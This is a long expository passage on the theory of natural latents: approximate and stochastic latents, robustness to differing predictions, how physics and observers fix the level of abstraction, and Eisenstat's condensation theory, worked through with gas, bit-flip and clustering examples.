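When measurements share little information, the errors are large by comparison. Measurements with a correlation of 0.5 share only 0.21 bits. The latent that best balances the two errors has about 0.085 bits each of mediation error and redundancy error, so it leaves about 40% of the shared information unexplained. A perfect mediator would have a redundancy error of at least 0.29 bits for each measurement, which is more than all the information they share.

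When the chunks share several features, tolerance can remove some features from the latent as well as blur others. According to *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026), the best latent reduces every strongly shared feature to the same leftover correlation and omits weakly shared ones. For example, two weather stations might have temperature readings with a correlation of 0.9 and wind readings, unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of 0.4. If we tolerate a leftover correlation of 0.5, the best latent contains a blurred temperature and nothing about the wind. If we tolerate only 0.3, it contains information about both.

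A stricter tolerance can therefore add a whole feature, which changes the level of detail as well as the precision. The post predicts that shared concepts will lose features one at a time as observers move further apart. It derives this for normally distributed variables, which it calls a toy case, so it is an open question whether the concepts of people or neural networks lose features this way.

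### Between the largest redund and the smallest mediator

Daniel C gives a more general account of the choice in the LessWrong post *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*. He imagines increasing the entropy of a latent from zero and asks when more detail improves one condition without harming the other.

In the example with bits, four regions of gas share the bit P, X1 and X2 also share A, and X3 and X4 also share B. When each region is its own chunk, the largest redund is P and the smallest mediator is (P, A, B). For more than two chunks, the mediation error is the sum of the chunks' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, all given the latent.

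| Latent | Entropy | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, summed over the four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| P, A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P, A, B | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| P, A, B and a die roll | about 5.6 | 0 | about 14.3 |

Going from nothing to P removes 3 bits of mediation error without adding redundancy error, because every region reveals P. Dropping the die roll from the last latent doesn't increase the mediation error, because the roll explains nothing about the regions. But between P and (P, A, B), each extra bit of detail reduces the mediation error by 1 bit and adds 2 bits to the summed redundancy errors. In Daniel C's account, a system has an approximate natural latent when this range is small, and an exact one when the two ends of the range coincide.

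With a loose tolerance, we therefore have to choose between levels again, even for a fixed chunking. No single region has a redundancy error above 1 bit for any of the first four latents. With a tolerance of 1 bit, (P, A), (P, B) and (P, A, B) count as approximately natural. P also counts with a tolerance of 2 bits, and none of these latents counts with a tolerance below 1 bit.

Daniel C also proves that the redund with the most entropy determines every other redund. If it failed to determine one of them, the two together would form a redund with more entropy. His matching result for mediators applies only when there is a mediator that every other mediator determines. In the exact case with two chunks, that mediator must be a natural latent, because each chunk is itself a mediator and so must determine it on its own. Without a natural latent, the upper end of the range need not be a single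 latent.

Noise can also suddenly widen the gap between the two ends. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026), a copy of a fair bit has a 1% chance of being replaced by a new random bit. The largest exact redund then drops from 1 bit to 0, although the bit and its copy still share 0.955 bits of information.

### Latents with added randomness

The blurred temperature depends on a random error that is in neither reading. Such a latent is called stochastic, whereas a deterministic latent can be computed exactly from the data. The difference matters for translation because Bob can't compute the random part of Alice's latent from anything he knows.

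Wentworth and Lorell wanted to work only with deterministic latents, which give cleaner guarantees. In April 2025 they offered a prize for showing that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* suggested the intuitive method of writing the latent as a string of bits and discarding the later ones. The data may largely determine the early bits, while the later bits are mostly random, so discarding them should leave a nearly deterministic latent that is almost as good.

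The thermometer example shows why this is harder in general. We can make a deterministic latent by rounding the first reading to the nearest half degree, but the second reading will sometimes fall on the other side of a rounding boundary. The mediation error is about 0.5 bits, and the second reading leaves about 0.74 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value. The errors total about 1.25 bits, twice the 0.62 bits for the temperature blurred by 0.1°C.

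In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that the errors need to grow no more than ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof after failing to repair it.

Lorell settled the question a year later with the computer-checked proof in *Redux*. For two chunks, the best deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Readers used AI systems to reduce this factor to 698 and then to 96, and one of them proved that it can't be lower than 1.948. Another computer-checked proof covers any number of chunks, with a factor that depends on that number.

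The conjecture is therefore true, but the guarantee is still too weak for many practical cases. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits. For the thermometers, it guarantees only a total error below 60 bits, which is about ten times the information the readings share. Lorell's numerical searches suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

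The result limits the sum of the errors, and a comment on the proof shows why it can't limit each error separately. In the earlier example of a fair coin flip and a copy that is wrong one time in ten, a latent could reveal the first flip 1% of the time and be blank otherwise. This reduces the mediation error slightly, from 0.531 to 0.526 bits, and creates a redundancy error of only 0.005 bits. We can adjust the detail in a stochastic latent continuously, but a deterministic latent can't make so small an improvement. It must either be constant, which leaves the mediation error at 0.531 bits, or distinguish some outcomes, which creates a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits.

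### Two agents with slightly different predictions

So far Alice and Bob have agreed exactly about the probabilities of the observables. The theorem is robust to small errors in mediation and redundancy, but much less robust to small differences between their predictions. Wentworth and Lorell showed this with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Let X1 be a million random bits that someone sends through a communication channel, and let X2 be the million bits that come out. If the channel works, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and unrelated to X1. Alice is nearly certain that the channel works, and thinks the probability that it is broken is 1 in 2⁵⁰. Bob is equally certain that it is broken.

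Wentworth and Lorell measure the difference between these predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence, in bits, that one agent expects to see against the other's predictions. When X1 and X2 match, as Alice expects, she gave that outcome about 2⁵⁰ times the probability Bob did, so the divergence is about 50 bits. It is about the same in the other direction, and tiny compared with the two million bits they are predicting.

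Now consider their latents:

- Alice can use X1 itself. It is an exact mediator, and X2 also reveals it unless the channel is broken. Her redundancy error is about a million bits times 1 in 2⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit.
- Bob can use an empty latent, with only one possible value. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is again about a billionth of a bit, because he almost rules out any connection between X1 and X2.

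Both latents are natural with only very small errors, yet Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. In larger examples, this gap can be arbitrarily large relative to the divergence between their predictions, while the errors are even smaller. So no theorem can guarantee that a small divergence implies a small difference between natural latents.

### Replies to the counterexample

In several replies, readers question whether Alice and Bob are close. Alice and Bob disagree completely about what will probably happen, and a divergence of 50 bits is small only relative to the size of the system. One reader suggested comparing predictions by the actions they would justify instead. Wentworth and Lorell agree that another measure might avoid the problem, but they want to keep using divergence because it fits with thermodynamics and information theory.

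Other readers doubted there was a problem to avoid. A short scientific paper can overturn a theory of the brain, and we would expect researchers who read it to adopt new concepts. In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole, but add that the agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment. Here the experiment would be easy, because if the first 70 bits of X1 and X2 matched, Bob would think the channel about a million times more likely to be working than broken.

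Another reader thought that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis, along with a probability for each. We can turn this into a latent that suits both agents by making its value the shared string if X1 and X2 match, and "broken" if they don't. Alice expects a match, so for her this latent is practically equivalent to X1, while Bob expects "broken", so for him it carries almost no information. Its errors are far below a billionth of a bit under either agent's predictions. For someone who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, its redundancy error is about 1 bit, compared with about half a million bits for X1. But Alice has little reason, based on her own predictions, to prefer it to X1.

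Wentworth and Lorell also proposed choosing latents by resampling, or drawing a new value for each chunk from its distribution given the other chunks. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still contain very different amounts of information, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for resampled latents, but they call it mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

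Another theorem identifies latents that stay approximately natural when the probabilities change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* considers a weighted average of several predictive distributions. If a latent is approximately natural for the average, and remains so as the weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the average.

If the latent stays natural for all weights, the proof is immediate, because we can give one distribution all the weight. The more useful version requires only that very small changes in the weights leave the errors unchanged. The redundancy error of the average is at least the weighted average of the separate redundancy errors, so a distribution with a weight of one quarter can have at most four times the redundancy error of the average. We need the condition on small changes to limit the mediation errors as well.

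A reader illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. Suppose "market factors" are a natural latent for the average, and remain one when the firm changes the weights. Then market factors must be a natural latent in every model. If one model produced random prices, giving it more weight would stop market factors from being a natural latent for the average.

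The same reader then asked about two models with different latents. One uses the average rise of the whole market, and the other uses a separate average for each sector. If every sector contains many stocks, each latent is approximately natural for its own model. The market average fails for the sector model because it doesn't explain why stocks in the same sector move together. The sector averages work for both models, since in the market model they are all nearly equal. A firm that is unsure which model to trust therefore has a reason to keep the sector averages, although a firm that is sure of the market model would gain almost nothing from the extra detail.

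## Do physics, the senses and the observer's aims narrow the choice of level?

The parts of a system can be moments in time as well as regions of space. Let X1 be the state of an isolated gas now, and X2 its state some time later. The amount of detail in the natural latent depends on how precisely we describe the gas and how long we wait.

Suppose first that X1 and X2 record the position and velocity of every molecule perfectly, and that the molecules obey the deterministic, reversible laws of classical mechanics. Each state then determines the other, because one could run the laws forwards or backwards. X1 is always a mediator, and here it can also be recovered from X2, so the complete microscopic state is the natural latent. The energy of the gas is only a redund, because it can be calculated from either state but explains almost none of the connection between them.

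No real observer has perfect accuracy, and collisions quickly magnify any error. If a billiards player's aim is slightly off at the start of a long row of balls, the first ball hits the second off-centre and sends it away at a larger angle. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly the spacing between the balls divided by their diameter. If the balls are ten diameters apart, the player loses about one decimal place of accuracy at each collision. A molecule of air travels nearly 200 diameters between collisions and collides several billion times a second, so even thirty decimal places of accuracy would be lost within a few nanoseconds.

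The exact laws still preserve all the information, but what the observer knew at the start now concerns digits too fine to measure. The digits the observer can measure depend on details that nobody knew. Energy remains predictable because collisions conserve it. Wentworth's annual research update, *The Plan* (2025), argues that after a short time the energy, the number of molecules and the volume summarise everything that any human, alien or superintelligence could use to predict the gas.

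The update connects this to what Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, which states that information can travel a long way in time or space only if the system approximately conserves it. As a message passes along a chain, the information it carries about its origin can fall but never rise. Since it can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off, and from then on each step passes on all the information that remains.

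For a fixed amount of gas in a rigid container, knowing the energy is equivalent to knowing the temperature. The gas has two nested natural latents between an earlier and a later time. The latent is the complete state for an observer with perfect accuracy, and the energy for one with limited accuracy who waits long enough.

### Three bits that forget at different speeds

There can be further levels between these extremes. Wentworth and Lorell describe them using Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the present one. A chain has timescale separation if, after some number of steps, its state splits into a part that has almost certainly stayed the same and a part that is almost independent of where it started. The first part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last.

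For example, take three independent bits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1. At every step the fast bit flips with probability 0.1, the middle bit with probability 0.0001 and the slow bit with probability 0.0000001. If a bit flips with probability p at each step, the chance that it differs from its starting value after n steps is ½[1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ]. Let X1 be the starting values of all three bits and X2 their values n steps later. The latents in the table consist of starting values.

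| Steps | Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Larger redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | middle and slow bits | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 3,000 | middle and slow bits | almost 0 | 0.77 |
| 3,000 | slow bit | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 30,000 | slow bit | almost 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | nothing | almost 0 | 0 |

After 10 steps, the fast bit carries almost no information about its starting value and the other two have almost certainly not changed, so the middle and slow bits together are approximately natural. After 30,000 steps, only the slow bit still carries information about its starting value. After 100 million steps, none of them does, and the natural latent is empty.

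At 3,000 steps no latent fits well. The middle bit differs from its starting value 23% of the time. If the latent includes the bit, the later state leaves 0.77 bits of uncertainty about the latent. If the latent omits the bit, it fails to explain the 0.23 bits of information about it that the two states share. Adding random noise to the latent, as with the thermometers, reduces both errors to about 0.08 bits, but that is still about a third of the information the latent was supposed to explain.

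With a tolerance of 0.05 bits for each error, two bits that flip rarely give separate levels only if one flips at least 120 times as often as the other. At this tolerance, we can include the middle bit for gaps of up to about 56 steps and omit it for gaps of more than about 6,700. Between these limits, which differ by a factor of about 120, neither fully including the bit nor omitting it keeps every error within the tolerance. The same factor applies to any bit that flips rarely. If the speeds of two such bits are closer than that, the latent starts to lose the second bit before it has completely lost the first, so it loses detail gradually as the gap grows.

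Physics supplies discrete levels only where timescales are well separated. In hot gas in a vacuum flask, for example, molecular detail fades in nanoseconds while heat takes hours to leak out, so the energy is the natural latent for time gaps of a second or a minute. After a week the gas has reached room temperature and its original energy no longer matters. But the length of the gap is part of the chunking, and the gas does not determine how long it should be.

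### A shelf of candidates

Wentworth accepts that agents have some choice of concepts but argues that the candidates are few. One reason he gives is that many chunkings lead to the same latent, as with well-separated regions of a single gas.

He also argues that space and time rule out most of the chunkings that mathematics allows. For example, one could describe the world using variables that mix the states of five distant patches, instead of describing each small patch separately. In *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, he replies that such mixtures make little sense in our universe, where causes act locally, and that an evolving creature's senses would not normally deliver them. This is a good reason to ignore chunks that combine scattered regions of two gases, but it doesn't help us choose between two whole gases and two regions of one gas, since all of these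 are local.

His third argument comes from clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items. A standard method starts with a guess at the average member of each group, assigns every item to the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different groupings, but usually only a few groupings are stable. Wentworth expects concepts to behave similarly. He compares choosing them to choosing "which books to take off of a shelf" stocked by the environment, rather than picking points on a continuum.

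People can change which clusters exist by changing the objects in the world. If minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters, manufacturers could build vehicles of every intermediate shape until the clusters merged, but nobody could merge them just by looking at the existing vehicles differently.

The comparison makes it plausible that concepts come from a discrete list, but it doesn't determine which level to choose. In the standard method, someone usually has to choose the number of groups beforehand. With a small number, a collection of animals might divide into species, and with a larger number, into breeds. Both divisions can be stable, so "dog" and "Dalmatian" can both be on the list.

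In slides from a talk at the Topos Institute, Wentworth presents it as an empirical fact that we can pick chunks of the world whose summaries are small compared with the world itself. One could therefore choose a level by favouring chunkings with small summaries. But that rule alone would favour chunks that share nothing, because their summary is empty.

### The grey three-legged dogs

Adragna, a reader on LessWrong, objected that the list of candidates is long. The members of any subset of a collection of dogs share whatever all dogs share, plus whatever else they happen to have in common. The grey dogs with three legs, for instance, would have a latent that amounts to "dog, three-legged and grey". A hundred dogs have about 10³⁰ subsets. No learner could acquire a concept for each, so we need some principle for predicting which ones it will acquire.

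The definition of a natural latent rules out many of these candidates. A latent contains information that was uncertain beforehand. If we pick out dogs because they are grey and have three legs, we already know their colour and number of legs, so these facts add no bits to the latent. To qualify, the members of a subset must share something further. Dalmatians do, but grey three-legged dogs may share little beyond what all dogs share. Small subsets also fail, because they contain too few dogs to make two informative samples.

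This still leaves many groups with a little extra in common. Three-legged dogs, for example, may have had more accidents than other dogs. A LessWrong post titled *Reply To* answers the complaint that there are too many natural abstractions by treating naturalness as a matter of degree. On this view, a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured across the algorithms that can efficiently learn our universe. That would make "Dalmatian" much more natural than "grey three-legged dog". But we would need to know what those algorithms favour to rank "Dalmatian" against "dog", and that is much of what Adragna was asking.

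Other critics doubt that the environment alone selects the level of detail, even for a gas. Physicists often measure the entropy of a gas by counting the microscopic states that fit its large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such states. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count those instead, but classical mechanics does not determine the size of a cell. The entropy of the exact probability distribution also stays constant as the gas evolves, and only the entropy calculated from cells increases. These critics conclude that the loss of detail that makes energy natural results partly from how physicists describe the gas.

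Someone must choose the cells, but the choice makes little difference to this example. Halving the cell width along each of a molecule's three position and three velocity coordinates adds six bits per molecule to the entropy of every large-scale state, so the differences in entropy between these states stay the same. Smaller cells postpone the effects of chaos by a few collisions at most, and the gas conserves its energy whatever the cell size.

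The choice of which quantities to describe matters much more. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) compares a large-scale description to a map, which is useful because it leaves things out for a purpose. It asks whether a few parameters can describe "the phenomena of interest" within a specified tolerance, and which simplification causes the least distortion. Someone has to choose the phenomena, the tolerance and the measure of distortion before these questions can be answered.

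### Levels that predict themselves

A criterion from research on complex systems appears to avoid these choices. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for large-scale variables that predict themselves. Their model is a computer program. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the particular electrons that represent them. In general, let Z be a variable that one can calculate from the microscopic state X at each moment. Z is self-predicting, or "informationally closed", if

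I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z)

This means that someone who has followed Z could not predict it any better by also knowing the microscopic details.

The Ehrenfest model, a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers, shows how the test works. At each step we choose one of n molecules at random and, with probability q, move it to the other chamber. If the left chamber holds z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, so we can predict the number of molecules on the left from its current value without knowing which molecules are there.

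A coarser variable can fail the test. Suppose we record only whether the left chamber holds more than half of the 40 molecules. With 21 molecules on the left, a single move can change the answer, whereas with 35 it takes at least 15 moves. The exact number therefore helps predict the coarser variable.

The criterion thus rejects some levels but does not single one out. Rosas and colleagues show that the self-predicting variables form a hierarchy, with the complete microscopic state at one end and a constant at the other. A constant passes because predicting it requires no details. In another of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly linked communities, two with 10 nodes each and three with 20. The walker's exact node, its community and the size of that community are nested variables, and all three pass.

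Pure noise also passes the test, because neither its own past nor the microscopic details help to predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing the smallest model that predicts each variable as well as possible. For both noise and a constant, that model has a single state, so noise and a constant count as equivalent. This removes duplicates from the hierarchy but leaves several levels.

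Many of the levels come from symmetries. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) proves that a symmetry in the way a Markov chain evolves produces a self-predicting level, and that part of a symmetry produces a more detailed one. In the Ehrenfest model all the molecules behave alike, so any way of dividing them into groups gives a self-predicting level, which records how many molecules from each group are on the left. There are 4,140 ways to divide eight molecules into groups, so a gas of eight molecules has at least that many self-predicting levels.

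Rosas also tested the idea on a network of 400 artificial neurons that stores patterns and settles into one of them. The patterns were the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image on a square grid. One level recorded only the evidence for each letter, and another also recorded whether the letter was a mirror image. For levels derived from the symmetries, the current state predicted the state 250 steps later much better than it did for random groupings with the same number of values. The symmetries distinguish good levels from arbitrary ones, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer "the letter R" to "a mirror-image R".

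Self-prediction also differs from naturality. In the Ehrenfest model, the influence of each molecule's starting chamber fades at the same rate as the influence of the starting number of molecules on the left. No time gap is therefore long enough to erase the individual positions while preserving the total. The total predicts itself well, but it is never the natural latent between an earlier and a later state of the gas.

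The paper does offer a practical reason to prefer coarse levels. An observer who tracks every molecule using only noisy measurements must keep a probability for every possible state. By Rosas's estimate, one update of these probabilities would take a supercomputer about fourteen days for 40 molecules and about forty thousand years for 50. Updating probabilities for the total number alone would take a few millionths of a billionth of a second. An observer who cares only about the total should therefore track only the total, but this shortcut doesn't help someone who wants to know where a particular molecule is.

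### What an observer can see and what it wants

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) questioned Wentworth about observers with different interests. Soto suggested that the concept of pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns, but would not be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule.

Wentworth replied that even this person would do best with the usual summary. The molecule's later position is part of the later state of the gas, and the pressure, temperature and volume contain everything an ordinary observer can predict about that state. The only exception he allowed was a question with no predictable answer. Someone interested only in the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position, for example, would need no summary.

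Soto objected that we can't work out where a particular molecule is from the pressure, so a person could divide the possible states by that molecule's position instead. Wentworth answered that observers can't freely choose which differences to track, because their senses determine what they can distinguish. A person who can't measure molecules precisely can't predict where one will be much later, however much they care about it. The only choice left to observers is whether to discard more information.

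Soto concluded from this that natural abstractions depend on the observer after all, because different senses distinguish different things. Wentworth agreed. In terms of latents, better senses add observables to each chunk, which can add detail to a natural latent but can't remove any. Senses therefore set an upper limit on detail, and two observers with different limits may both have natural latents, one containing all the detail of the other.

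An observer's aims can reduce the detail further. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) includes them in the definition of a large-scale description. The observer chooses a quantity to predict and a period over which to predict it, and two microscopic states count as the same if they lead to the same predictions for that quantity. These choices determine the level of description.

With the three flipping bits and a gap of 10 steps, the natural latent contains the middle bit and the slow bit. Someone who wants to predict only the slow bit needs only its earlier value, and someone who wants to predict only the fast bit needs almost no information, so the natural latent is enough for either person. It is enough for any aim, because once a mediator is known, the rest of the earlier state doesn't help predict any feature of the later state, so an aim can justify dropping part of a natural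 latent but never adding to it.

If aims matter, an AI system with unusual goals might develop concepts unlike ours. Soto asked why this did not worry Wentworth, whose plan for AI safety depends on finding human concepts inside such systems. Wentworth answered that many agents don't know in advance what they will need. He compared them to players in a game who find out how to win only near the end. Until then, they should gather resources and keep any information that might be useful. Such agents should learn many natural abstractions and be able to pick up new ones when needed. He thinks humans already have this ability, and that the AI systems he worries about will too.

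On this account, differences in senses may also come to matter less. Human eyes can't detect infrared light, but people built thermal cameras and now reason about heat patterns almost as if they could see them. Soto found it plausible that general agents would end up with similar sets of concepts, though he wanted quantitative arguments. He also considered defining a natural abstraction as one that works well for most observers on average, but noted that this definition would achieve little if observers differed widely.

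Wentworth's argument gives good reason to expect general agents to understand one another's concepts, but much weaker reason to expect them to use the same level of detail. An agent that can learn any abstraction in its environment can learn "animal", "dog" and "Dalmatian". The more general Alice and Bob are, the more candidate meanings they share when Alice uses a new word.

### The cat and the mouse

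Another LessWrong exchange was about which of these candidates deserve attention. A commenter argued that realistic agents end up with a "fractal of latents", with more detail wherever they look, and that they must ignore nearly all of it to communicate. The commenter worried that the theory of natural latents would give obscure microbe species as much weight as the things that matter.

Wentworth proposed favouring, by default, latents that extend over more of space and time. The features that cats share are spread over all the cats on Earth, while one cat's genome is confined to that cat's cells, so an agent chosen at random is more likely to need the shared features than the genome. Particular circumstances can override this default, for example if the agent lives near that cat or meets it repeatedly.

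The commenter replied with the example of a mouse, which has to find cheese and avoid cats without being distracted by dust. It has to avoid the cat every time, including the first. Dust is far more widespread than cats but matters far less to the mouse. The commenter added that the features cats share across the world may not be what matters most about them, and suggested that their combined effect on ecosystems might matter more.

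The presumption also works poorly for choosing between nested categories. A broader category covers at least as much of the world as any narrower one inside it, so volume alone would favour "animal" over "dog", although people usually say "dog". We need a reason to prefer the extra detail in narrower categories, and Wentworth's exception for nearby or familiar things provides one only if we already know the agent's circumstances.

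Similar doubts arose in a discussion of eddies, the whirls that form in moving water. A commenter pointed out that a learner guided by the amount of evidence would easily form a concept of boulders, which are large and long-lasting, but would be slow to form one of eddies, which are rare, varied and brief. Another participant replied that an eddy has enough redundancy, because if you cover a random quarter of a video of one, you can make a decent guess at what is underneath. The first commenter accepted that this might make an eddy a natural latent, but said a newcomer still would not learn what the word means. Someone who hears "eddy" while watching the video could take it to mean the water, the background or the centre of the whirl.

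## Can a single model keep every level instead of choosing one?

A model can contain more than one latent. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory in which every set of observables may have its own latent. One model could then store what all dogs share, what only Dalmatians share and what is unique to one Dalmatian. The main theorem of condensation establishes how closely two good models of this kind must agree.

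### Notebooks at an information desk

In *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, Demski imagines clerks at an information desk who answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is labeled with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook labeled with any of them. The notebooks are judged only by how much text the clerks have to fetch, and less is better.

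Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains them, the clerk carries the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. If one notebook covers everything, the clerk carries all of it for every visitor. The clerk carries the least when differential equations have a separate notebook labeled with both subjects.

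In the mathematical version, observables replace the questions and latents replace the notebooks. Each non-empty set S of observables has a latent Y_S, which may be empty. S is the scope of the latent. The latents whose scopes include X1 must together determine X1, and likewise for every other observable. To answer a question about a set T of observables, we need every latent whose scope overlaps T. The model's score for T is the total entropy of those latents:

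score(T) = Σ H(Y_S | every latent whose scope is larger than S and contains it), summed over all S that overlap T

The entropies are conditional because anyone who fetches Y_S also fetches the latents with larger scopes and can use them to read Y_S. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to repeat the material in the notebook on differential equations.

The score has a lower bound, where X_T stands for all the observables in T together:

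score(T) ≥ H(X_T)

The latents we fetch determine X_T, so they must contain at least as much information as X_T. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every T. In ordinary data compression, we try to reach the minimum only when T is the whole set of observables, so we have no reason to keep separate facts apart.

### The two gases again

The four regions of gas with shared bits have a perfect condensation. X1 and X2 contain P and A, and X3 and X4 contain P and B. Suppose that the private noise in each region is also one bit. The table compares four models:

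- "Copies" stores each region whole, as a latent for that region only.
- "One latent" stores everything in a single latent for all four regions.
- "Joint" stores (P, A, B) in one latent for all four regions, and each region's noise separately.
- "Separate" stores P for all four regions, A for X1 and X2, B for X3 and X4, and each region's noise separately.

| Question about | Minimum (bits) | Copies | One latent | Joint | Separate |
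|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| X1 and X2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| X1 and X3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| all four | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only the last model reaches the minimum every time. It uses seven of the 15 possible scopes. The joint model contains the same information, but someone who asks about X1 has to fetch B, which is unrelated to the first gas.

The scopes matter as much as the contents. If we left X1 out of the scope of P, we would have to store a second copy of P with X1, and a question about X1 and X2 would require 5 bits instead of 4. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a similar example with three words from one topic, and argues that a concept consists of both a piece of information and what that information is about.

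The top row of the table shows a weakness. For a question about a single region, whole copies require no more retrieval than separate latents, so the only reason to store P separately comes from questions about several regions at once. Demski finds the assumption of such questions hard to justify except by its results. If visitors asked only one question each, compressing each answer separately would minimize retrieval, and no shared concepts would appear. Counting storage as well as retrieval would restore a reason to share, but nobody has yet worked out that version of the theory.

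### What two perfect models must have in common

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Any single observable in a latent's scope is enough to work out the latent.
- Once we know the latents whose scopes contain a given latent's scope, that latent is independent of all the others, except those whose scopes lie inside its own.

Alice and Bob can each find a perfect condensation of the same observables and still have different individual latents. Where Alice stores A, Bob might store a bit that records whether A equals P. He also fetches P, so he can still rebuild X1 and X2, and his score is the same as hers. But his bit alone gives no information about A. The same can happen with the gases. If both agents store the pressure for all four regions, Alice might add the temperature of the first gas where Bob adds its density, which carries the same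 information once the pressure is known.

Alice and Bob must agree on the combined information in each latent and all those above it, meaning those with larger scopes that contain its own. For example, Alice's P and A together contain the same information as Bob's P and his comparison bit.

The uniqueness of natural latents explains why. Each of Alice's latents whose scope includes both X1 and X2 can be worked out from X1 alone or from X2 alone, so together these latents are a redund. They are also a mediator, because Alice has no other latents that connect X1 with X2, so they form the natural latent over X1 and X2. The same is true of Bob's latents for X1 and X2, so the two collections are equivalent. To add X3 to the set, we repeat the argument with two new chunks, X3 and the information that X1 and X2 share. We can continue this way for a set of any size.

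A perfect condensation therefore contains the natural latent over every pair of observables. In the example, we can read off (P, A) for X1 and X2, (P, B) for X3 and X4, and P for X1 and X3.

### Natural latents for larger sets

Results from 2026 extend this connection beyond pairs. For any set T of two or more observables, the latents whose scopes include at least two members of T together form a weak natural latent over T. They mediate between the members of T because every other latent has at most one member of T in its scope. They are weakly redundant because each of them can still be recovered from another member of T if one is missing.

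This gives (P, A, B) for all four regions. For X1, X2 and X3 alone, it gives (P, A), because B concerns only one of them, X3.

The collected latents are also a strong natural latent if each one applies to every member of T, so that T has no lower structure, meaning nothing that only some of its members share. The set of X1 and X2 meets this condition, but adding X3 breaks it because A connects X1 with X2 but not with X3. Imperfect condensations yield approximate natural latents in the same way.

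We can also turn a natural latent into a condensation by giving it a scope that includes every observable, storing each observable itself in a latent of its own, and leaving every other latent empty. If the natural latent is approximate, the condensation's score exceeds the minimum by at most about twice the latent's error. Nothing lies above the natural latent in this model, so two agents must agree on that latent by itself. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents is thus a special case of the theorem about condensations.

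### When no model is perfect

Some systems have no perfect condensation. In the earlier example of three bits, X3 records whether X1 and X2 differ. Any two of the bits are independent, so no latent with any content can be worked out from each of two bits alone. A perfect condensation would therefore have to store the three bits separately, but then answering a question about all three would take 3 bits, when their joint entropy is only 2. X1 and X2 are unrelated until we know X3, and then each determines the other. Demski traces the failure to relations of this kind, and notes that some systems have no good approximation to a perfect condensation either.

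Two imperfect models of these three bits can have completely different latents for the same scope. Alice could store X1 with the scope {X1, X3} and X2 with the scope {X2, X3}, and calculate X3 from the two. Bob could store X3 with the scope {X1, X3} and X2 with the scope {X1, X2}, and calculate X1. Each model reaches the minimum for six of the seven possible questions and exceeds it by 1 bit for the seventh. But for the scope {X1, X3}, Alice's latent is X1 and Bob's is X3, and these share no information.

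Most realistic systems fall short of perfection for a milder reason. Consider 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters. The clusters belong to two groups, and clusters in the same group have centres close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal. We can model the points in several ways:

- We can generate them one at a time, each from all the earlier ones. A question about the first point then costs the minimum, but a question about the last point requires the information for all 36.
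- We can have a neural network turn one list of random numbers into all 36 points at once. The whole list is then necessary for any question, so the score is good only for a question about all the points.
- We can store the shape for all 36 points, a centre for each group, a centre for each cluster, and whatever is peculiar to each point.

The last model scores much better for most sets of points. The centres and the shape become separate latents because each applies to a different set of points. The model keeps both the group centre and the cluster centre, which describe the same point at two levels of detail.

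Its score is still not perfect. The excess for any set of points equals the uncertainty about the latents that remains after we see them. We can estimate a cluster's centre fairly well from one of its points, but we learn little about its shape. If the three shapes are equally likely, we still have almost log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of uncertainty about the shape.

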